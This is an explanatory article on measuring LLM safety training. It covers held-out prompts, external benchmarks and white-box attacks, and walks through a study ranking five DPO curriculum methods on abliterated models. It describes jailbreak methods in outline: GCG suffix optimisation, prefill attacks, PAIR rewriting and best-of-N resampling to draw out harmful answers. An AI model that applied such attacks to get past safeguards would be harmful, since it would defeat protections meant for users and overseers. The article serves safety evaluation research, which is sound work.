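# Testing safety training on held-out, external and adversarial prompts, and why the results disagree

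## What the three tests measure

A language model continues a prompt by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating until the answer is complete. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. After this stage, it may continue a request for burglary instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then use safety training to make the model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

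Evaluators test safety training in three main ways. A held-out test set consists of prompts that come from the same source as the training data but that the developers kept out of training. An external benchmark is a set of harmful instructions collected independently of that data. A white-box attack uses the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) to search for a version of each request that gets a harmful answer. Each test estimates a different quantity, so a model can look safe on one and unsafe on another even when all the results are correct.

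### How safety training works

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) describes safety training as typically a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and some form of preference training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on harmful requests followed by refusals, raising the probability of each token in the refusal. The training data also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers.

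Refusals can be a small part of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open family of models, uses similar proportions. Safety prompts make up 5.1% of the fine-tuning prompts for its Instruct models (110,295 of 2,152,112) and 10.3% of the prompts in the preference stage that follows. The 95% figure applies only to the toxic prompts the researchers tested.

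Each item in preference training has a prompt and a pair of responses, one to prefer and one to reject. Earlier methods used these pairs to train a separate reward model, which then scored the language model's answers during further training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

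For safety, the preferred response is usually a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. Either a person or the model itself can write the refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared the two, using a system prompt to make the model refuse, and chose the model's own refusals. Training on the human-written ones made the model refuse too much and forget other skills, because they were so unlike its own prose.

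Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, write the DPO loss for a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻ to a prompt x as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. Each fraction is the factor by which training has raised or lowered a response's probability. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, the constant β controls how strongly the loss penalises moving away from the frozen copy, and 𝔼 is the average over all pairs. Training lowers the loss by making the safe response more probable relative to the unsafe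 one.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the safe response 1,000 times more likely than before and the unsafe one 1,000 times less likely, the loss drops to about 0.22 with β at 0.1, the value that Kumar and colleagues use. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most.

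The natural way to check DPO is preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the safe response a higher probability than the unsafe one. Measuring it takes little compute because the model does not have to write anything, but it is a poor guide to what the model will write. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to use DPO to make a small Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse. In one, accuracy on the training pairs reached about 100%, but the model's freely written answers did not change.

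Any particular answer of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability. Training can therefore make the refusal in a pair a billion times more likely than the harmful answer in that pair, while the model still writes a different harmful answer that isn't in any pair.

Refusal is also not the only safe behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training for GPT-5. A supervised stage teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a deliberately high-level one and a refusal that points to alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes answers, receives scores, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The score is a helpfulness rating multiplied by a safety rating, so a clearly unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. Counting refusals would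 not measure how safe such a model is, so the definitions below count harmful answers instead.

### Two averages

Let h(x) be the chance that prompt x gets a harmful answer. Because the model picks tokens at random, one prompt can get nine refusals and then a harmful answer, which would put h(x) around 0.1. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and estimates it by sampling many answers to the same prompt. Many of the paper's queries had a probability above zero but below 1%.

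The value of h(x) depends on the sampling settings and on what counts as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion for harm from the judge, which is the model, classifier or person that applies the criterion in practice. For now, we assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

Write P for the distribution behind the harmful training prompts: roughly, the process that produced them, with its particular websites, annotators and instructions. The held-out rate is the mean of h over P:

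$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[h(x)]$$

An evaluator estimates R_P by having the model answer held-out prompts and grading the answers. (The Portuguese model illustrates why preference accuracy on held-out pairs does not estimate R_P.) A low R_P supports the claim that the model learned the intended behaviour and did not merely memorise the training prompts, but only for prompts of that kind.

The external rate has the same form, with prompts from another distribution Q:

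$$R_Q = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,[h(x)]$$

A low R_Q supports the broader claim that what the model learned in safety training extends to new requests. How much broader the claim is depends on Q. Because Q is only one distribution, a good score on one external benchmark does not guarantee a good score on another.

R_P and R_Q are average-case measurements that weight each prompt by how often it occurs, so a severe failure on a rare prompt barely changes them. Jones and colleagues point out that this can mislead even when the test prompts match real use, because deployment involves far more prompts than testing. If the mean of h is one in 100,000 and users send a million independent requests from the same distribution, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.995%. A test with 1,000 prompts would most likely have found no harmful answers.

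### The worst case

Someone who wants a harmful answer does not draw prompts at random. They reword the request until something works. To describe this, let A be a set of allowed modifications, such as every way of appending 20 tokens to the request. The worst-case rate takes, for each request, the largest h that any modification in A can reach, and averages the results over requests:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\max_{a\in A} h(a(x))\right]$$

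The idea comes from research on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) defined a set of allowed perturbations for each data point and aimed to defend against the one that causes the highest loss. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrasted the average of these highest losses, the adversarial risk, with the ordinary expected risk.

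For images, A is naturally limited to pixel changes small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no such limit, so the evaluator has to choose one. The judge also has to grade each answer against the original request, as in the framework of Chouldechova and colleagues. Otherwise an attack that changed the subject could count as a success.

A low R_adv supports the strongest claim of the three, that the model stays safe even when someone searches for failures. But the claim covers only searches within A. For example, a model that stays safe whatever string an attacker appends to the prompt might still fail when the attacker writes the first words of its answer.

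R_adv, measured under attack, is at least as large as R_Q, measured without one, if both use the same requests and A includes the option of leaving a request unchanged. The maximum for each request is then at least h(x), so the average of the maxima is at least the average of h(x).

In practice either condition can fail. Kumar and colleagues ran their white-box attack on 398 requests from a different collection than their external benchmarks, so the attack success rate could be lower than the benchmarks' harmful response rate. An attack that always appends a string never tries the bare request. The string might confuse the model or provoke a refusal, in which case the attack does worse than the bare request would. R_P can be higher or lower than either of the other rates, since the training source may contain easier or harder requests than Q.

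Nobody can compute the maximum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. A real attack tries a tiny fraction of them and selects one candidate per request. That candidate's h cannot exceed the maximum, so the attack's expected score is a lower bound on R_adv.

When Uesato and colleagues re-attacked several published defences for image classifiers with a stronger search, one defence's accuracy fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%. A year later Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that most papers proposing defences soon turned out to be wrong.

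A high attack success rate is therefore more informative than a low one. A high rate shows a weakness if the judge's labels are correct, though Chouldechova and colleagues warn that nonsense strings can produce garbled answers that judges misclassify as harmful. A low rate might reflect a strong model or a weak attack. For example, Kumar and colleagues ran one of their attacks, a random search, only once per request without restarts, and they call its results a lower bound on what a larger search would achieve.

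### A toy example

An imaginary model gives a harmful answer to 2% of requests about common kinds of harm and 30% of requests about rare kinds. For simplicity, it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so h(x) is either 0 or 1.

In the training source, 14% of the prompts concern rare kinds of harm. In the external benchmark, 39% do. These shares are real: Kumar and colleagues found them when they compared their training data with their external benchmarks, counting a category as rare if it supplied under 5% of the training prompts. The failure rates are invented. The two averages are then

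- held-out: 0.86 × 2% + 0.14 × 30% = 5.9%
- external: 0.61 × 2% + 0.39 × 30% = 12.9%

The harmful response rate more than doubles because the mix of categories has changed, although the model is the same and no category has become harder.

Now let an attacker try 1,000 modifications of each request, and suppose that each one independently has a 0.5% chance of being one that works. All 1,000 fail with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.7%, so the search succeeds on 99.3% of requests. In general, if each of k independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

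$$1-(1-p)^k$$

So a model that fails on about one in eight benchmark prompts fails on nearly all of them under adversarial search, again without any change to the model.

Treating the tries as independent is a simplification that could overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Modifications resemble one another, so when one fails, similar ones probably fail too, and 1,000 tries may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But real white-box attacks use information from inside the model to guide their tries. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 attack that optimises a string of tokens appended to the request, uses the model's gradients to decide which tokens to try next.

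Requests also differ in how likely each try is to succeed. Suppose the average chance per try is still 0.5%, but half the requests have a chance of 1% and the other half have none. A thousand tries per request then succeed on almost all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate is 50% instead of the 99.3% expected if every request had the same chance. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by fitting a distribution of success chances across requests, while still treating tries on the same request as independent. From 100 tries per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

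### Repeated tries are not a maximum

Most models do not give the same answer every time, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ also applies to sending one prompt k times, without any search. If h(x) is 1%, then 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, even though the chance on each try is still 1%. The worst-case rate R_adv measures how reliably the best modification works on a single try, whereas in many published attack success rates, a request counts as broken if any of several tries succeeds.

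Chouldechova and colleagues take the figure of 392 from a real comparison. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Their attack drew 392 answers per request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG drew only one. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them does not show which attack is better.

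Chouldechova and colleagues then tried simply repeating prompts on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. They ran 160 unmodified prompts from another study 50 times each, using a setting that makes the model's choices unusually random, and got a success rate of 83%. That study had reported 31% for a single try, but it used a different judge, and some of the prompts were fairly innocuous.

The number of tries can decide which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that only makes random surface changes to the text of the request had the lower success rate on a single try but the higher one by the fifteenth.

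## A worked example: five training methods ranked by three tests

Kumar and colleagues trained each of three language models with five methods, then ran every resulting model through a held-out test, three external benchmarks and a GCG attack. They wanted to improve DPO rather than compare safety tests, but their results show that the ranking of the methods often differed from test to test.

The first version of the study, published in May 2026, had one training run for each combination of model and method. The November version has three, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes a run's random choices). The figures below are averages over the three runs unless labeled as single runs.

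### Models and training data

The models were Meta's Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B. The standard releases already refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers started from "abliterated" copies, which other people had edited to remove the refusals. Any safe behaviour at the end should then come mostly from the new training. Before that training, the copies gave harmful answers to 73–94% of external prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

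The training pairs came from two public datasets: PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) and the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs). Each pair has a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, but these labels don't reliably show which responses are safe. GPT-4o-mini, the OpenAI model used as the judge throughout the study, classed 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The annotators had picked the safer of two responses, and often both were harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes collecting separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness for part of the data, but even the response preferred for harmlessness is unsafe when both responses are.

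HH-RLHF has the opposite problem. The judge classed 87.2% of its rejected responses as safe. In one pair, a user asks for a US senator's home address. The rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one begins by agreeing to help, so DPO on that pair would teach a model to comply.

Kumar and colleagues say this happens because "rejected" in HH-RLHF means less helpful, not less safe. That is true of most of the dataset. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) found that about 73% of it is conversations in which people wanted ordinary help with subjects such as cooking and history. In the rest, annotators tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of two responses.

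The same audit also gives reason to doubt the chosen responses. Of the 4,200 it covered from the "harmless" part of the dataset, 43.7% were harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 11.8% were proper refusals or explanations of the harm. If 43.7% of the chosen responses in 27% of the dataset are harmful, about 12% of all chosen responses should be harmful. The judge's estimate was 6.6%. The two estimates cover different subsets and use different criteria, but GPT-4o-mini may well have rated some harmful answers as safe.

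To clean the data, the researchers kept only pairs in which the judge rated the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. That left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, or 11.8%. This filter removes inverted labels but not useless answers, because nonsense counts as safe.

They then set aside 2,185 pairs as the held-out test set and 1,093 for choosing settings, and dropped training pairs whose prompts appeared in either set. This left about 7,400 pairs for training. The held-out pairs therefore come from the same two datasets as the training pairs and passed the same filter, with the same judge.

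### Five ways to order the pairs

All five methods use the same DPO loss and number of training steps. They differ in the order of the pairs and in whether the frozen reference copy in the loss ever changes. The new methods are based on curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to hard ones.

To score difficulty, the researchers had the untrained model write its own answer ŷ to each prompt. A small encoder then turned that answer and the pair's two responses into vectors, written e, which lie close together when texts have similar meanings. The score is

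$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A high score marks an easy pair, because the model's own answer already resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. The five methods use the scores as follows:

- Standard DPO ignores them. It takes the pairs in random order and keeps the reference copy fixed.
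- Sequential goes from the easiest pair to the hardest.
- Sqrt-Competence draws at random from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows with the square root of training time. A quarter of the way through, the pool holds half the pairs.
- Curri-DPO splits the pairs into three groups by difficulty and trains on one group at a time, in random order. After each group, the newly trained model becomes the reference copy for the next.
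- Staged-Competence, the researchers' own method, uses the same three groups and changing reference copy, with a growing pool inside each group.

The researchers used LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. They did not test whether the results hold when training changes all of a model's weights.

### The tests

The researchers measured preference accuracy on the held-out pairs by comparing the raw probabilities of the two responses. They left out the reference copy because two of the methods change it during training. For the external benchmarks, AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI, the models wrote answers and the judge graded them.

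The GCG attack used 398 requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing attacks. For each request, the search ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step and produced a 20-token string. The researchers ran the search on the original models, with their refusals intact, then applied the same strings to all the trained versions, which makes this a transfer attack. They also ran a prefill attack on 400 prompts, starting the model's answer with the first 20 tokens of a known harmful one.

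They tested only standard DPO and Staged-Competence against three additional attacks, each optimised from scratch against each trained model, with 40 HarmBench requests per attack. BEAST builds a string token by token from the trained model's own predictions. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request up to ten times based on the trained model's answers. The third is the random search mentioned in the previous section.

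### The results

Averaged over the three models, the two methods that went through every test compare as follows.

| Measure | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, held-out pairs | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| Harmful response rate, three external benchmarks | 23.5% | 9.9% |
| Attack success rate, GCG alone | 23.9% | 8.8% |
| Attack success rate, all five attacks | 37.4% | 20.9% |

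The first row alone makes the choice of method look unimportant. Preference accuracy is close to its ceiling, which could hide a real improvement, so comparing errors is fairer. Staged-Competence reduces the share of wrongly ranked pairs by about an eighth, from 13.8% to 12.0%, but it reduces the external harmful response rate by more than half and the attack success rate by 44%.

Preference accuracy is similarly flat across all five methods.

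| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 88.9% | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| Sequential | 88.6% | 86.3% | 84.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 89.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |
| Curri-DPO | 90.6% | 89.2% | 84.5% |
| Staged-Competence | 90.0% | 88.8% | 85.3% |

On any one model, the best and worst methods are between 1.8 and 3.2 points apart.

Every model trained with Staged-Competence or standard DPO refused at most 1.6% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Staged-Competence therefore did not get its better safety results by refusing everything. It did slightly worse on general knowledge, scoring 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than standard DPO on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

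The advantage of Staged-Competence over standard DPO shrank somewhat between the two versions of the study. In the single runs from May, the average external rate was 21.8% under standard DPO and 5.7% under Staged-Competence, a gap of 16 points. With three runs, the gap is 13.6 points.

### How far to trust the judge

All the behavioural results depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels, so the researchers checked a sample by hand. They drew 100 answers that GPT-4o-mini had labelled harmful and 100 it had labelled safe, spread across the models, the external benchmarks and three conditions (untrained, standard DPO and Staged-Competence). Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without knowing GPT-4o-mini's label or which model had written the answer.

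The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with them on 93% of the answers. Three other judges agreed less often on the same sample: Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%, Llama-Guard-2-8B on 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 82%. When GPT-4o-mini was wrong, it had almost always called a harmful answer safe. Of the 100 answers it had called safe, 13 were harmful, while only one of the 100 it had called harmful was safe.

Kumar and colleagues infer that their reported harmful response rates are slightly too low for every method. They argue that the true gap between methods is, if anything, larger than reported, because standard DPO produces more harmful answers for the judge to miss. The gap is larger if the judge misses the same share of each method's harmful answers. If it misses one in ten, for example, the true external rates are 26.1% and 11.0%, and the gap grows from 13.6 points to 15.1.

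The audit did not measure that share directly, however. It measured how many of the answers judged safe were really harmful, and a safer model has more answers in that group. Suppose the audit's error rates apply equally to both methods. The corrected rates are then

- standard DPO: 0.99 × 23.5% + 0.13 × 76.5% = 33.2%
- Staged-Competence: 0.99 × 9.9% + 0.13 × 90.1% = 21.5%

Under this assumption, Staged-Competence is still better, but its harmful response rate more than doubles and the gap narrows to 11.7 points. Separate error counts for each method would help decide between the two assumptions, although 200 answers are too few to estimate those counts well.

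The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also selected the training data. A model that learned to write unsafe responses that GPT-4o-mini labels safe would score well on the benchmarks, and only the human labels could reveal the problem.

### Where the rankings reverse

The rankings reverse most clearly on Qwen3-8B. Curri-DPO has the highest preference accuracy of the five methods, 89.2%, but also the highest attack success rate under GCG, 34.3%. Staged-Competence is 0.4 points lower on preference accuracy, or about nine of the 2,185 pairs, but its attack success rate under GCG is only 13.4%.

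A rank correlation summarises how well two tests agree across all five methods. Rank the methods from best to worst on each test, take the difference d between each method's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of methods. This measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when two tests give the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. On Qwen3-8B the ranks are:

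| Method | Preference accuracy | AdvBench | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curri-DPO | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Staged-Competence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Standard DPO | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Sqrt-Competence | 5 | 2 | 2 |

For preference accuracy and AdvBench, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 9. They add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The same calculation gives −0.3 for preference accuracy and GCG, and 0.7 for AdvBench and GCG. Taken at face value, the rankings from the two tests of behaviour roughly agree, and the ranking from the held-out test is almost unrelated to either.

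But five methods are too few to support that conclusion. Of the 120 ways to order five items, 14 have a correlation of 0.7 or more with any given order, so two unrelated tests would agree this well about 12% of the time. Some methods are also nearly tied. Sequential, standard DPO and Sqrt-Competence are within 0.3 points of one another on preference accuracy, about as much as the results vary between seeds. Reversing the order of these three would raise the correlation with AdvBench from 0.2 to 0.6.

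The single runs from May gave very different results. AdvBench and GCG ranked the five methods on Qwen3-8B in the same order, and preference accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with both. Sqrt-Competence came last on AdvBench and GCG in May but second on both in November. The researchers also changed the data split between May and November, so chance differences between runs may not be the only reason. An evaluator who computed the correlations in May would have concluded that the held-out test predicts the other two quite well.

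In both versions, Curri-DPO and Staged-Competence have nearly the same preference accuracy on Qwen3-8B, but Curri-DPO behaves much worse. In the May version, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time against Curri-DPO and 8.3% against Staged-Competence, and the AdvBench rates were 21.3% for Curri-DPO and 0.4% for Staged-Competence. Curri-DPO may not be the worst of the five under GCG. Standard DPO scored 31.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between seeds, so the two could easily change places.

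### Preference against behaviour

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the held-out test measured only preference accuracy, while the benchmarks and attacks measured behaviour.

Models with almost the same preference accuracy can differ widely in how often they give harmful answers. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the training on the original models, with their refusals intact. After standard DPO, the original Qwen3-8B had a preference accuracy of 89.9% and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of AdvBench prompts in a single run. After Curri-DPO, the abliterated Qwen3-8B had a preference accuracy of 89.2% but gave harmful answers to 36.4% of the prompts.

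The pattern recurs with different training data. The researchers built a larger set of 45,175 pairs from another public dataset, BeaverTails, and trained the abliterated Qwen3-8B on it, again with a single run per method. Preference accuracy was similar for standard DPO (61.0%) and Staged-Competence (62.1%), but their average harmful response rates on external prompts were 58.5% and 23.2%.

Preference accuracy did track behaviour when the researchers varied only the amount of training data for Staged-Competence on Qwen3-8B. As the data increased from 50% to 75% to 100% of the original set, preference accuracy rose from 84.4% to 87.3% to 89.6%, and the AdvBench rate fell from 53.3% to 13.5% to 0.4%. These are also single runs, but they suggest that preference accuracy can track progress within one training method, even though it is a poor basis for choosing between methods.

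### A weak version of the adversarial test

GCG is a white-box attack, so a worst-case test would require optimising its strings against the models under test. The researchers instead optimised them to overcome the refusals of the original models. The models under test had lost those refusals and then learned new ones, so a string that overcame the old refusals might do little against the new ones.

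The results for the untrained abliterated copies suggest that the GCG figures are hard to interpret even on their own. These copies refused very little. Two of them gave harmful answers to about 94% of AdvBench prompts without any attack, yet all three gave harmful answers to only 67% to 69% of the HarmBench requests with GCG strings added. The HarmBench requests may be harder, or the strings may have garbled some of the answers. Kumar and colleagues do not report how the models answered the same 398 requests without the strings, so readers cannot tell how much the attack increased the rate of harmful answers.

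The attacks optimised against each trained model look stronger. Against Yi-1.5-9B after standard DPO, GCG succeeded 16.4% of the time and the random search 38.3%, although GCG tried 256,000 candidates per request and the random search only 1,280. The random search covered just 40 requests, so its figure is imprecise, but the gap is large.

Staged-Competence does better than standard DPO under all five attacks on all three models, so that result does not depend on transfer, although the difference under PAIR on Llama 3 8B is within one standard deviation. The ranking of all five methods does depend on transfer, because Sequential, Sqrt-Competence and Curri-DPO were not tested against the three re-optimised attacks. The correlation of −0.3 is therefore between preference accuracy and results on transferred GCG strings, and the correlation with results under a true worst-case attack could be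 quite different.

### Yi's different starting point

Another reversal appears when we compare models instead of methods. Under standard DPO, Yi-1.5-9B has the lowest preference accuracy of the three models (83.6%), but also the lowest harmful response rate on AdvBench (2.1%) and the lowest attack success rate under GCG (16.4%).

Before training, Yi's abliterated copy gave harmful answers to 73.3% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 93.8% for Llama's and 94.2% for Qwen's. That lower starting rate cannot fully explain why Yi also had the lowest rate after training, because Yi improved more in relative terms. In the single runs, standard DPO cut Yi's AdvBench rate by a factor of about 49, Llama's by 5 and Qwen's by 2.4. Under GCG, the three copies' rates before training were within two points of one another.

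Perhaps the edit that removed Yi's refusals was less thorough, and DPO only revived what remained. Three different people made the three abliterated copies, so the edits may well differ in kind. The original models' near-zero AdvBench rates after the same training fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it. If it is right, we learn more about the copies than about the tests by comparing the models.

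The same doubt applies to the study's finding that the advantage of Staged-Competence grows with model size. On the external benchmarks, the advantage was 1.5 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion, but the two smaller copies came from one person and the largest from another.

### How different the external prompts are

The remaining candidate explanation is distribution shift: the external prompts may differ from the training prompts in ways that make them harder. Kumar and colleagues checked for a difference with a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

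1. Take equal numbers of items from two sources and label each item with its source.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If both sources have the same distribution, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With n test items, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). For 400 items that is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence of a difference. In one experiment by Lopez-Paz and Oquab, a small neural network detected the difference between papers on Bayesian methods and papers on deep learning in every trial. When both samples contained Bayesian papers, it reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials. An accuracy near 50% is weaker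 evidence that the sources match, because a better classifier might still find a difference.

Kumar and colleagues encoded every prompt as a vector and trained a simple classifier to distinguish training prompts from benchmark prompts. They report the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random benchmark prompt higher than a random training prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. It was 0.503 for distinguishing two halves of the training data from each other. A second encoder gave nearly the same results.

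So the benchmarks are out-of-distribution, but we can't tell from a high AUC what the difference is or whether it matters for safety. Datasets are often easy to tell apart. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that classifiers can identify which of several large text datasets a passage came from. For image datasets, *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) traced the success of such classifiers to differences in resolution rather than content.

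A classifier could also rely on a superficial difference here. The AdvBench prompts that Kumar and colleagues quote are commands, such as an instruction to outline a plan, while the training prompts they quote are questions, so a classifier could separate the two by grammar alone. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend looking at the items on which the classifier is most confident, which would help show whether this is happening.

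The AUC is also a poor predictor of failure. AdvBench is the easiest benchmark to separate from the training data, so it would be the hardest for the models if separability determined difficulty. In the single runs with standard DPO, it was the hardest for Qwen but the easiest for Llama and Yi. The AUC alone also can't explain why one training method does better than another, because all five were tested on the same prompts.

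The researchers also compared the kinds of harm in the training and benchmark prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini sort all the prompts into eleven categories of harm, plus one for prompts that were not clearly harmful. The rare categories made up 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the benchmark prompts, which are the shares used in the toy example. Models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to 29.7% of benchmark prompts in the rare categories and 16.5% of those in the common ones.

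That supports the idea that a changed mix makes the benchmarks harder, but the effect is small. Weighting each category's harmful response rate by its share of the benchmarks gives an overall rate of 21.6%. Weighting the same rates by each category's share of the training data gives 19.2%, so the changed mix accounts for 2.4 points. The effect was much larger in the toy example because the invented failure rates were further apart than the real ones.

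A category's rarity in the training prompts doesn't reliably predict how often the models fail on it either. Malware and cyberattacks make up 2.1% of the training prompts and illegal activity 26.1%, yet their harmful response rates are similar, at 24.2% and 21.6%. Child sexual abuse is the rarest category in training, at 0.9%, and the models gave no harmful answers to such prompts. Some of the highest rates are for political campaigning (43.5%) and unqualified professional advice (42.3%), where harmful answers are harder to distinguish from acceptable ones.

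The study doesn't show how the models would have answered the held-out prompts. If standard DPO had a harmful response rate of about 19% on them, as it did on the external prompts, the external prompts would be scarcely harder, and most of the apparent gap between the tests would exist because the held-out test measured preference instead of behaviour. A held-out rate of 2% would point to a failure to generalise. The 2,185 prompts were available, and having the models answer them would have taken little more effort than running the external benchmarks.

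## Building the held-out test set

To build a held-out test set, evaluators have to set some prompts aside and remove any copies or near-copies of them from the training data. They have to do this before training starts, because they can't undo a test prompt's effect on the model afterwards.

### Splitting by prompt

Preference data often has several response pairs for the same prompt. The original version of Curri-DPO, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, ranks four responses to each prompt and makes three pairs from them. If an evaluator picks 20% of such pairs at random for the test set, each test pair has a 96% chance of sharing its prompt with a training pair, because the chance that the other two pairs are both in the test set is only 0.2², or 4%. The evaluator should therefore split the data by prompt, so that all the pairs for a prompt stay on the same side.

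If the prompts come from several sources, splitting each source in the same proportion gives the training and test sets the same mix. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) did this with 15 benchmarks, using about 60% of each to fit a patch that strengthens refusals and the other 40% for its main results. A shared random seed kept the split fixed.

### Removing near-duplicates

Two prompts can differ by one word or a greeting, so splitting by prompt is not enough. The usual tool for finding such near-copies is MinHash. It treats each prompt as a set of tokens and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number in either:

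$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The method works as follows:

1. A hash function assigns every token a number that is effectively random. For each prompt, keep only the smallest number among its tokens.
2. Two prompts have the same smallest number with probability J. Every token in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the prompts match only if that token is in both.
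3. Repeat with, say, 100 hash functions. Each prompt now has a signature of 100 numbers, and the share that match estimates J.
4. To avoid comparing every prompt with every other, cut the signatures into 20 bands of five numbers and compare only prompts that match on a whole band.

Two prompts with similarity J have a 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰ chance of matching on at least one band. That chance is 99.96% when J is 0.8 and about 5% when J is 0.3, so the shortcut finds nearly all close copies and skips most unrelated prompts.

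Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, pooled harmful prompts from seven public sources, removed near-duplicates with MinHash, and then split the pool into 41,000 prompts for development and 2,000 for testing. Because they removed near-duplicates before splitting, no detected pair can be divided between the two sets.

MinHash compares words, so it misses paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for paraphrases by turning texts into vectors, finding the training items closest to each test item, and asking a language model whether each match was a real duplicate. They then ran standard filters on the duplicates they found in two programming benchmarks. A filter that combined MinHash with a search for shared 13-word runs removed at most 0.09% of the duplicates. All the filters together removed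 10.9% for one benchmark and 0.6% for the other.

The second step, asking a language model, matters because different tasks can have similar vectors. Even among the closest matches, those with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates.

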